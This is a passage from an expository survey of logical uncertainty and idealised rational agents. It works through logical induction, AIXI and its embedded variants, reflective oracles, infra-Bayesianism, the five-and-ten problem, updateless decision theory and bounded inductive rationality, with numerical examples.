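The method avoids the problem of logical omniscience by ignoring the formula and using only the calculated heights, much as Garber ignored the internal structure of his sentences. The error bar therefore depends on the initial assumption. The trapezium rule is usually far more accurate than this error bar suggests when the curve is smooth, but the true error could be many times larger than the error bar if the curve has a narrow spike between two of the points. Researchers choose assumptions to suit the problem, and use such methods to solve differential equations and to tune machine learning models when each trial takes a lot of computation.

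### How the approaches compare with logical induction

| | What it covers | Speed | What supports its estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Every sentence of a formal language | Far too slow to run | No fast trader can exploit its prices without limit, but accuracy has no deadline |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Questions drawn from a known distribution | Polynomial time, sometimes after very costly preparation | No fast rival has a noticeably smaller average error at late stages |
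| Heuristic estimators | Any quantity about which someone can supply arguments | Faster than sampling on wide random networks | The arguments found so far, with no general guarantee |
| Probabilistic numerics | Integrals, equations and similar calculations | Fast enough for everyday use | An assumption about the function |

Only the last two have produced usable numbers, and they also depend most on a person to supply an argument or an assumption.

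Logical induction and heuristic estimation also treat arguments differently. Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor wouldn't automatically assign the twin prime conjecture a higher probability on seeing the counting argument. It would eventually learn to rely on such arguments if their predictions kept coming true. A heuristic estimator should respond to the argument immediately, but it would have no track record for judging how reliable such arguments are.

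In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and needs some degree of confidence about what the program will do before any proof is available. Levine offers logical induction as one answer. Kosoy's estimator would need a distribution that such programs are drawn from, and there may be no optimal estimate if this program is one of a kind. A heuristic estimator could start from the program's code, but its estimate would be only as good as the arguments someone had found. A logical inductor needs neither a distribution nor arguments, but the probability it assigns to a claim about the program could be badly wrong on any given day.

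## Combining mathematical and empirical uncertainty

An agent that has to predict an unfamiliar program usually finds it running inside something, such as a thermostat or another agent. It may be unsure both what the program will do and whether the thermostat really runs that program. The agent can't always handle these uncertainties separately, with logical induction or a heuristic estimator for the mathematics and Bayes' rule for the thermostat. Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and finding it may take a computation that the agent can't finish.

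### A lamp and an unfinished computation

Suppose a sealed machine with a lamp is one of two kinds. If hypothesis H1 is true, the machine runs a certain long computation and lights the lamp only if the result is "yes". If H2 is true, the machine lights the lamp at random, with probability 0.2. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. It hasn't finished the computation itself, but based on partial work, it has a credence of 0.7 in "yes" under either hypothesis. Let E be the observation that the lamp lights.

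| Combination | Probability beforehand | Chance of E | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, yes | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| H1, no | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| H2, yes | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| H2, no | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.45, which is the overall probability of E. If the lamp lights, conditioning gives

Pr(H1 | E) = 0.35 / 0.45 ≈ 0.778

Pr(yes | E) = (0.35 + 0.07) / 0.45 ≈ 0.933.

Here an observation has also changed a belief about mathematics, whereas in the earlier example of the box with two programs, a calculation changed a belief about a physical object. The probability of "yes" rose from 0.7 to 0.933. Had the lamp stayed dark, it would have fallen to 0.509, and the probability of H1 to 0.273. The lamp is evidence about the result of the computation even though it cannot affect that result. People rely on the same kind of evidence whenever they use a pocket calculator. Someone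 who types in 271 × 28,099 and reads 7,614,829 on the display becomes more confident that this is the product because they think the device probably multiplies correctly.

Once the lamp has lit, H1 can be true only if the result is "yes", so H1 can't be more probable than "yes". An agent that raises H1 to 0.778 therefore can't leave "yes" at 0.7. The agent also has to keep track of the probabilities of combinations of mathematical and empirical claims. If it kept a separate list for each kind of claim and multiplied 0.778 by the remaining 0.067 for "no", it would give "H1 and no" a probability of about 0.052, although the lamp has ruled that combination out.

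If the agent then finishes the computation and gets "yes", the probability of H1 rises to 0.35 / 0.42 ≈ 0.833. If it gets "no", the probability falls to 0. The average of these, weighted by the probabilities of the two answers (0.933 and 0.067), is 0.778 again, so the agent doesn't expect further thinking to raise or lower its belief on average. It would have reached the same final beliefs by computing first and looking afterwards.

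### From one computation to a whole theory

As Hacking proposed, the calculation counts both "yes" and "no" as possible, although one of them is mathematically impossible. Its short list of combinations is much like Garber's pocket calculator. The method works here because the agent could write down every combination and knew how each one related to the lamp. Thirty unfinished computations would have more than a billion combinations of answers, and there is a worse problem than the size of the list.

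The facts of a whole theory depend on one another through proofs that the agent hasn't found. Since no program can compute a coherent distribution over Peano arithmetic (PA), a computable prior over mathematics contains no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant say this is why conditioning on theorems can make beliefs swing wildly.

The swings don't stay inside mathematics. If q is the agent's credence in "yes" apart from what it learned from the lamp, then

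Pr(H1 | E) = q / (q + 0.2).

If a troll's theorems pushed q down to 0.01 and up to 0.99, the agent's probability for H1 would move between 0.048 and 0.832. The agent would keep changing its mind about what is in the sealed machine, even though the troll never mentioned the machine.

Demski and Garrabrant allow an exception for a restricted domain with a carefully chosen prior, and the lamp is an example. A larger restricted domain is the set of arithmetic claims that a search of limited size can settle. Mercier and colleagues note that computable probabilities are available for these claims, but they reject the restriction as "draconian". It also wouldn't help a small agent much, because the probabilities are computable by running every search to the end, and the agent is uncertain because it lacks the computing power to do that.

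### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about what it will see. Suppose a universal computer, which can run any program, receives a stream of fair coin tosses as its program. It prints a sequence of 0s and 1s, and M(x) is the probability that this sequence begins with the string x. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1.

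A particular n-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs get more weight than long ones. A program can also use later coin tosses as a source of randomness, so the list includes worlds with random events.

M is called the universal semimeasure. It is only a semimeasure because some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). A program can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x. But it cannot compute how much weight is still to come, since that would require determining which programs will eventually print x.

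What makes M attractive is that it dominates every computable predictor. For each such predictor ν there is a constant C above 0 such that, for every string x,

M(x) ≥ C × ν(x).

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the bits the predictor will see. Then M gives every initial stretch of those bits a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole stretch falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times. Logical inductors have no comparable limit and may make any finite number of mistakes.

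Solomonoff's predictor gets this limit by being logically omniscient. It weighs each program by what the program actually prints, however long that takes to determine. In the lamp example, it would not need the figure of 0.7, because it would already have the result.

Hutter's AIXI adds choice to this kind of prediction. A world is now a program that receives the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward after each one. At each step AIXI does the following:

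1. Discard every program that would have returned something different so far, given the actions taken.
2. Weight each remaining program by 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length.
3. For each available action, calculate the average total reward up to some final step, assuming the best possible choice at every later step.
4. Take the action with the highest average.

AIXI requires even more computing power than Solomonoff induction. A program can approach M from below, but even a program that can revise its answers forever cannot approach AIXI's exact choices. It can only approach the choices of a version of AIXI that is allowed to earn slightly less than the best reward.

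### When the true world is missing from the list

The guarantees for Bayesian learning are strongest if the true world is one of the hypotheses that the agent considers. This assumption is called realisability, or in game theory a "grain of truth". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If the agent starts with positive probability on the true world, its predictions for the entire future eventually match those of someone who knew the truth from the start. This holds even if the world isn't stable or repetitive.

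Without realisability, an agent's beliefs may never settle, even in very simple cases. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are 12 ahead, the agent is more than 99% sure of the first hypothesis, and when tails are 12 ahead, it is more than 99% sure of the second. With a fair coin both happen infinitely often, so the agent keeps switching between the hypotheses. Its forecasts are also badly calibrated, since most of the time it gives heads a probability close to 60% or 40%.

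Demski and Garrabrant list oscillation and poor calibration among the possible failures. An agent may also make arbitrarily bad estimates of averages and hidden quantities, and may misidentify what causes what. An agent that starts with a probability of 1/2 on a hypothesis is still guaranteed to assign the whole sequence of observations at least half the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. In the coin example this guarantee offers little reassurance, because both hypotheses are poor.

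This means that AIXI's predictions remain nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, even in an uncomputable world. But all the results showing that AIXI acts well assume realisability. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether it acts well without that assumption.

Their main concern is that AIXI satisfies realisability by being much larger than any world it considers. An embedded agent has no room for a full model of its world, so the true model can't be among its hypotheses. The possibility that physics is uncomputable worries them less.

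### Observations in a logical market

A logical inductor doesn't depend on realisability in this way. The criterion holds even if none of its traders has an accurate overall model of the world. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sentences on the market needn't all be about mathematics. Some could be sentences of arithmetic and others descriptions of bits in a webcam image, and the same market would learn about both.

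One way to do this is to add each observation to the deductive process as if it were an axiom. On the day the lamp lights, the process outputs E along with that day's theorems, which rules out every world in which the lamp stayed dark. Traders who bought shares in E make money and can risk more from then on.

The other way is to divide one price by another to get a conditional price. If "H1 and E" costs 35 cents and E costs 45 cents, the price of H1 given E is about 78 cents, as in the calculation by hand. If "yes and E" costs 42 cents, the price of "yes" given E is about 93 cents.

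Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. This also holds when a new sentence is added every day, as long as a program can quickly write down the list of sentences. Conditioning a logical inductor for pure logic on the axioms of PA therefore gives a logical inductor for arithmetic. The conditional prices converge because they meet the logical induction criterion, whereas the beliefs of Demski's Bayesian reasoner swung without end when it conditioned on theorems.

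However, the market is not guaranteed to respond correctly to the lamp, and H1 could cost 20 cents on the day after it lights. The prices would be guaranteed to improve over a long series of similar machines if the agent could later open each one and see which kind it was. The proofs also assume that a program generates all the axioms, but observations from a partly random world may not come from any program. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a market can take in one random bit a day, but they leave the details to later work, along with the whole problem of combining empirical and logical learning.

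They do prove a precise comparison with Solomonoff's predictor. Add to the language a series of yes-or-no claims b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on that no axiom mentions. These represent bits the agent has yet to see. For any string x, let P∞(x) be the final price of the sentence that says the first bits are x. There is a constant C above 0 such that, for every x,

P∞(x) > C × M(x).

So the final prices dominate the universal semimeasure M, just as M dominates every computable predictor. But M does not dominate the final prices, because for every constant c, some string x has a final price greater than c·M(x).

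The difference appears when the nth bit records whether the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. A logical inductor's final prices give positive probability to all the axioms of PA being true. M gives this a probability of 0 in the limit, because otherwise a computer fed coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing a completion of PA, which is impossible. This is also why conditioning Solomonoff induction on PA one axiom at a time can't turn it into a theory of logical uncertainty. Each step divides by a smaller probability, and those probabilities shrink towards 0.

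P∞ is a better starting point for learning than M, but it consists of the probabilities the market would assign to unseen bits after running forever. An actual inductor has only its prices on day n, which can be far from final when the bits start to arrive.

### Agents in each other's worlds

If two agents each predict the other by running the other's program, neither ever finishes, because each program includes a run of the other. AIXI avoids this loop only by excluding worlds that contain another AIXI. It considers only worlds whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour can't be approximated this way. A world with a second AIXI in it therefore breaks the realisability assumption for the first.

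Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing agent to the list doesn't help. Suppose Alice's best strategy isn't on Bob's list of what Alice might do. If Bob adds it, his beliefs change, and his own best strategy may change to one that may be missing from Alice's list. When she adds that strategy, her best strategy may change too. They need a list that already contains the best strategies of agents who use that list. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding such a list, known as the grain of truth problem, in 1993. For over twenty years, the only known solutions were small classes of strategies.

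In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which made a general solution possible. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. Ordinarily an oracle can't answer questions about programs that use it, so those questions require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that use the oracle itself. For example, a program can ask it whether a machine with access to the same oracle is more than 50% likely to print 1. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is higher than 50% and "no" if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly 50%. Programs can ask the same question with any other percentage.

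The random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine is more than 50% likely to print 1, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always said "yes", the machine would never print 1, and if it always said "no", the machine would always print 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle says "yes" half the time, the machine prints 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case in which a random answer is allowed. A logical inductor handles the sentence about its own price in a similar way.

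*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that solves Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents whose beliefs range over the class itself. If such agents play a known game repeatedly, they approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone. If they don't know the game either, they still approach one by Thompson sampling, which means choosing one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acting for a while as if it were true.

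Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, who both helped write the new paper, had announced a solution with Fallenstein in 2016. According to the new paper, the earlier one did not state or prove a fully correct answer to the original problem, because its results were about Thompson sampling rather than ordinary Bayesian players.

Reflective oracles remove one of the differences between AIXI and an embedded agent, because the agents and the rest of the world are all made of the same sort of program, but they don't remove the difference in size. Demski and Garrabrant object that these agents still need unlimited processing power and so know every consequence of their beliefs. In the lamp example, an agent could ask the oracle one question and replace 0.7 with 0 or 1.

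Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which exact AIXI is not, but Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limit-computable probabilities applies to them as well.

### Versions of AIXI that predict themselves

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to make it predict its own actions as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this variant joint AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It applies Solomonoff's method to a single sequence of alternating actions and observations, so each hypothesis must account for both the agent and its surroundings.

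Joint AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute to be on its list of hypotheses, so it may have good hypotheses about its surroundings but none that fits its actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the worst case, where the actions can be any sequence, in a world that repeats each action back to the agent. They show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match its action, even though every previous one has.

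The agent fails because it predicts with a semimeasure, whose probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. The missing probability goes to the possibility that the sequence stops. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets the agent learn this world and every other deterministic computable one. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling works for worlds with random events, but leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

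Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps separate beliefs about the world and about its own strategy. It predicts what it will do later and picks the best next action given that prediction. This is attractive for an agent with limited time because the prediction replaces a long planning calculation. Under some conditions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches that of AIXI. But the proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own strategy is on the list of strategies it considers, and Catt and colleagues didn't show that a suitable list exists. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle.

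Meulemans and colleagues combine self-prediction with a single set of beliefs. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes the agent and everything else. The agent revises its probabilities twice in each round, after it acts and after it observes the result. Each time, it multiplies the weight of each universe by the probability that universe assigned to that action or result, then rescales the weights.

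As a result, the agent's own action is evidence about the world. If two copies of the same program are playing a game, a description of the universe that specifies the program once and uses it twice is simpler than one that specifies two unrelated players, so it starts with more weight. The agent can then learn about the other player by observing its own actions. Decision theorists disagree about how the agent should use this evidence when choosing an action.

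To make sure that the true universe is on the list, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new construction they call a reflective universal inductor. This is a universal predictor that can assign probabilities to universes containing agents who use that same predictor. They prove that one exists, which shows that agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another. Like the oracle, it belongs to the theory of ideal agents and does not account for the shortage of computing time that makes the lamp example hard.

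### Hypotheses about part of the world

Kosoy's later work on infra-Bayesianism, developed with Alexander Appel since 2020, takes a different approach to realisability by allowing a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. Formally, such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the part described, instead of a single distribution. The agent prefers the course of action with the best worst-case expected result, meaning the expected result under whichever distribution in the set is least favourable to that action.

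One example of a partial hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. This leaves open the odd-numbered bits, which may come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. The agent declines bets on an odd-numbered bit because in the worst case it loses, but after seeing that bit it will bet on the next one. An ordinary Bayesian would also need a full hypothesis about the odd-numbered bits, and if the true one were missing from its list, the usual guarantees would no longer hold. A partial hypothesis can be true even though the agent is much smaller than the world. The aim is for an agent whose list includes a true partial hypothesis to do at least as well, in the long run, as that hypothesis guarantees.

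This suits the way people use knowledge, since almost everything anyone knows is about tables, chairs and other small parts of the world. The price is caution. An agent that plans for the worst case will turn down some bets that a reasonable guess would favour. In the lamp example, it could avoid putting a number on "yes" by considering every value of q from 0 to 1. After the lamp lit, the probability of H1 could then be anything from 0 to 0.833, if one conditions each distribution separately. (Infra-Bayesianism has a more careful rule for updating, which also keeps track of how the agent would have fared if it had seen something else.)

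Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) extends the approach to agents that are part of the physical world. Its hypotheses cover both the state of the world and the outputs of programs, as the lamp example requires. Wyeth and Hutter mention it only as one of the more extreme departures from AIXI. Even with partial hypotheses, finding the worst case in a large set may take more computation than the agent has available.

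### Thinking longer or looking again

An agent that is unsure about H1 can either work on the computation or watch the lamp again. Savage's bettor considered only the first option when deciding whether a remote digit of π was worth computing. If the agent keeps its probabilities for mathematical and empirical facts in one table, it can compare the two options in dollars.

Suppose the lamp has lit once, and someone offers the agent a bet that wins $10 if H1 is true and loses $30 if H2 is true. Taking the bet at once is worth

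0.778 × $10 − 0.222 × $30 ≈ $1.11

on average, so the agent would accept.

If the agent finishes the computation first, there is a 0.067 chance that the result is "no". A "no" would show that H2 is true and save the agent from losing $30. If the result is "yes", the agent takes the bet as before. Finishing the computation is therefore worth 0.067 × $30 = $2.

Now suppose the agent instead watches the machine run again. If H1 is true, the same computation gives the same result and the lamp lights again. If H2 is true, the lamp has an independent 0.8 chance of staying dark. The agent therefore has a 0.222 × 0.8 ≈ 0.178 chance of learning that H2 is true, and a second look is worth about $5.33. The agent should look again unless this costs at least $3.33 more than computing. But if, under H2, whether the lamp lights were decided once for all runs, the agent would learn nothing by looking again,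 and the computation would still be worth $2.

Under the standard theory, every computation is worth nothing, because a logically omniscient agent already knows the result. The $2 figure depends on the agent's credence of 0.7. If its partial work had led to a credence of 0.99, the computation would be worth only about 5 cents. Any method for deciding what to compute is therefore limited by the quality of the probabilities it starts from. Logical inductors do badly here, since on any given day their price for "yes" could be too inaccurate to show whether the computation is worth $2 or 5 cents.

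The agent also faces a regress, which may be the sort of paradox Savage feared. Working out that the computation was worth $2 was itself a computation. For a hard decision, the agent might spend longer comparing possible calculations than any of them would take, and deciding whether to compare them takes time too.

Metareasoning is reasoning about what to reason about. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of it that treats computations as actions and weighs the time each one takes against how much it is expected to improve the agent's decision. To keep this comparison manageable, they estimated the value of each computation as if the agent would act immediately after it. This stops the regress of reasoning about reasoning but causes some mistakes. For example, if two calculations would change the decision only when done together, the method assigns no value to either.

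A logical inductor does no metareasoning, but Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that it could help a separate program that does. A program working on Goldbach's conjecture with limited resources could query a partly trained inductor to find out which other facts are likely to bear on the conjecture. The program might sometimes decide that the best use of its time was to train the inductor further. Garrabrant and colleagues describe these ideas as "purely speculative".

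## Choosing when one's own choice is a mathematical fact

The agent watching the lamp compared computing with looking again by asking what would happen if it did each, although it was going to do only one. This is an odd question for an agent that knows its own program. A deterministic program facing a fixed decision has one output, which its code determines, just as the definition of π determines its 87,653rd digit. What the agent will do is therefore a logical question, and asking what would happen if it did something else means assuming a mathematical falsehood.

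### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Demski and Garrabrant show the trouble this causes with a choice that nobody should find hard, known as the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. The agent and its world are two short programs, A and U, and each can refer to the other's code. A works as follows:

1. Spend a long, fixed time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10.
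2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

U outputs 10 if A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5, so the agent gets whatever it takes.

Agent A takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 pays better, but it always finds such a proof if its search is long enough.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the sentence of arithmetic that means "Peano arithmetic (PA) proves P". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. As a single formula, it is

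□(□P → P) → □P.

In other words, PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P" only when it can also prove P itself.

Now let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P. Then A's search finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A outputs 5.
2. U therefore outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. A does not output 10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
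4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, because it only involves tracing two short programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Step 1 needs a proof short enough for the search to reach. Versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length deal with this when the search is long.)

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That statement is true because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. PA also proves "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 10", but the two statements don't contradict each other, because A never outputs 10 and so both are true. An agent that stopped searching before finding the spurious proof would take the $10, so extra computing power leaves this agent with less money.

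The agent could instead search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first one it finds about both notes. It would then take the $10, because a proof that works through U's code is short. But the spurious proof hardly depends on how U works, so it would come first again if we replaced U with a program that provably behaves the same way but is much harder to analyse.

### What would follow from an impossible choice

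The agent's mistake was to use the "if" of logic, which makes "if I take the $10, I get nothing" true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent needs a counterlogical, a "what if" question that has a sensible answer even though its premise is logically impossible.

Conditional probability doesn't supply one. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, then

Pr(get $10 | take $10) = Pr(get $10 and take $10) / Pr(take $10) = 0/0,

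which is undefined. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code always has this problem, because it knows its action before it chooses. A bounded agent may escape, but only if it hasn't worked out its own choice.

The standard account of "what if" statements, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, makes every such statement true when its premise is impossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, illustrate the problem with Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true, and "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false, but the standard account makes both true.

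Huang and Wen add impossible worlds, including some in which the laws of logic fail, and a function that picks out the worlds relevant to each premise. The second statement about Hobbes can then be false. But their logic takes this function as given, subject to a few constraints, whereas the agent lacks it and so doesn't know which impossible world to consult about the $10.

People manage this choice easily. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the $10 and thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is absurd but harmless, because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the better option, and nothing it does afterwards shows that the prediction was wrong.

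### Decisions based on a logical inductor

No agent can be sure that its hardware will work, and this small uncertainty removes the division by zero, but the agent can still draw unreasonable conclusions about unlikely actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will take the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, it expects to have gone insane, with many other bad consequences. It therefore goes left, even if the right path is better.

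A logical inductor's probabilities are better justified, because no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk by betting against them. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It uses that day's probabilities to estimate its payoff from each choice, and takes the $5 only if the estimate for the $5 is higher. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows that some logical inductors make this agent take the $5 forever.

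His example uses conditional bets, which both sides cancel if the condition turns out false. One trader starts with most of the market's money. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent consults the resulting prices and takes the $5. The trader's first bet is correct and its second is cancelled, so it loses nothing and can repeat both bets the next day. Another trader may correctly bet that the agent will get $10 if it takes the $10, but that bet is cancelled too.

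This case is easy to fix. If the inductor gave probability 1 to everything already proved and kept its prices consistent with that, it would also give probability 1 to the statement that taking the $10 yields $10. But the example represents decisions whose consequences the agent can't prove and has to learn from experience. The agent can't learn from actions it never takes, which is the first of Garrabrant's two obstacles.

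### Random exploration

An agent could make sure that it sometimes takes each action. In the version Garrabrant considers, if the market's probability that the agent will take a particular note falls below a threshold, such as 1%, the agent takes that note. The claim "I will take the $10 today" then behaves like the sentence about its own price, since a price below 1 cent makes it true. The agent takes the unfavoured note about 1% of the time, on days that the market can't predict. On those days the rich trader has to pay, and eventually the agent takes the $10 about 99% of the time.

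Because of exploration, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would deliberately choose badly about ten times. A deeper problem is that an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as an anomaly. But a habit of stealing would keep the agent from getting the job. An agent that learned about theft only from its random thefts would therefore misjudge the consequences of habitual theft.

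Garrabrant gives a numerical example of this by adding a bonus to the five-and-ten problem. On top of the note it takes, the agent receives $100 times the market's probability that it would take the $5. If it almost always takes the $5, the bonus is about $99 and it earns about $104 a day. If it almost always takes the $10, the bonus is about $1 and it earns about $11 a day.

The agent learns to take the $10. The market doesn't predict when the agent will explore, so on exploration days the bonus is the same whichever note the agent takes, and the $10 always brings $5 more. This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. Some decision theorists would defend the agent's choice, since nothing it does now can change the bonus. Garrabrant counts the result as a failure, because the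 agent misses out on the large bonus for being predicted to take the $5.

### Paying up because of a coin or a digit

The second obstacle concerns information that an agent might do better to ignore. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

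½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

After the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $100. An agent that conditions on tails no longer gives the heads case any weight, so it refuses to pay.

Keeping secrets has the same structure. In a game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then announces his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. To get the smaller loss, she has to keep a low card hidden even though showing it would save her money in that game.

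Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy it would have judged best before it learned anything. Such an agent keeps Alice's secret and pays the $100. To compare policies, it needs a prior, the probabilities it had before any observation. A logical inductor's price lists change from day to day, and they don't all come from conditioning one original distribution. Garrabrant knew of no way to give an agent that relies on them an earlier self whose policy it could follow.

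The problem is harder when a digit of π replaces the coin. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 if the 87,653rd digit is even, and pays $10,000 if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each case 50%, so a policy of paying looks worth $4,950, as with the coin. The post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which credits a problem of this kind to Wei Dai, considers an agent that must choose its decision procedure now but can calculate the digit later. The agent would probably want the procedure to pay even after seeing a proof that the digit is even.

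*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* points out that a weak agent asked to write a smarter one will write one that pays, so a smart agent that refuses acts against what its designer would have wanted. The post suggests that the smart agent should rely on a "logical prior" inherited from its creators, who couldn't calculate the digit. The agent should still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet.

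Nobody has a clear account of what this prior would be. Before the coin toss, an agent can know everything else it needs without knowing the result, but its ignorance of mathematics has no such natural starting point. If it defers to a late state of its beliefs, it may already have calculated the digit. If it defers to a very early one, it may not know enough arithmetic to work out what paying leads to, and a logical inductor's early prices may be nonsense. A sufficiently ignorant agent would even give 50% to "0 is even", and paying $100 because of that seems strange.

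It is also unclear what the predictor predicts. With the coin, it can work out what the agent's program does when told "tails". But if the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd. According to one comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, there is therefore no defined answer to what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even.

If the predictor runs the agent's program unmodified, a program that pays only when the digit is odd will keep its $100 when the digit is even, and when the digit is odd the predictor will see it pay and give it $10,000. The predictor could prevent this by replacing the program's calculation of the digit with the false answer "even". This is easy if a single marked subroutine calculates digits of π, but much harder if the relevant knowledge is spread throughout the program.

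So part of the puzzle comes from an incomplete description of the predictor, which is not a flaw in any decision theory. A full description would still leave open which earlier beliefs to defer to.

### Learning to choose without "what if" questions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid counterlogicals by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives. In each of a series of decisions, the agent chooses one of a finite number of options, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards the other options would have given.

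The agent compares itself with a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. It tests a hypothesis by choosing the option recommended. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

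- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, its tests must justify this. The hypothesis's record, which is the total of rewards minus promises over the tests, must fall without limit across the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment of x, which varies from round to round, or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. The payment is always exactly x, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays more than 0.49 on average,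 so the estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same holds for promises closer to ½, such as 0.499. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn about the larger of x and ½ on average. It can do this only by nearly always betting on the digit when x is below ½ and taking the sure payment when x is above ½.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can identify an option and a reward that the option guarantees, a BRIA earns at least that much on average in the long run. Its average reward also matches that of any option whose rewards look random to it but have means that a fast program can calculate.

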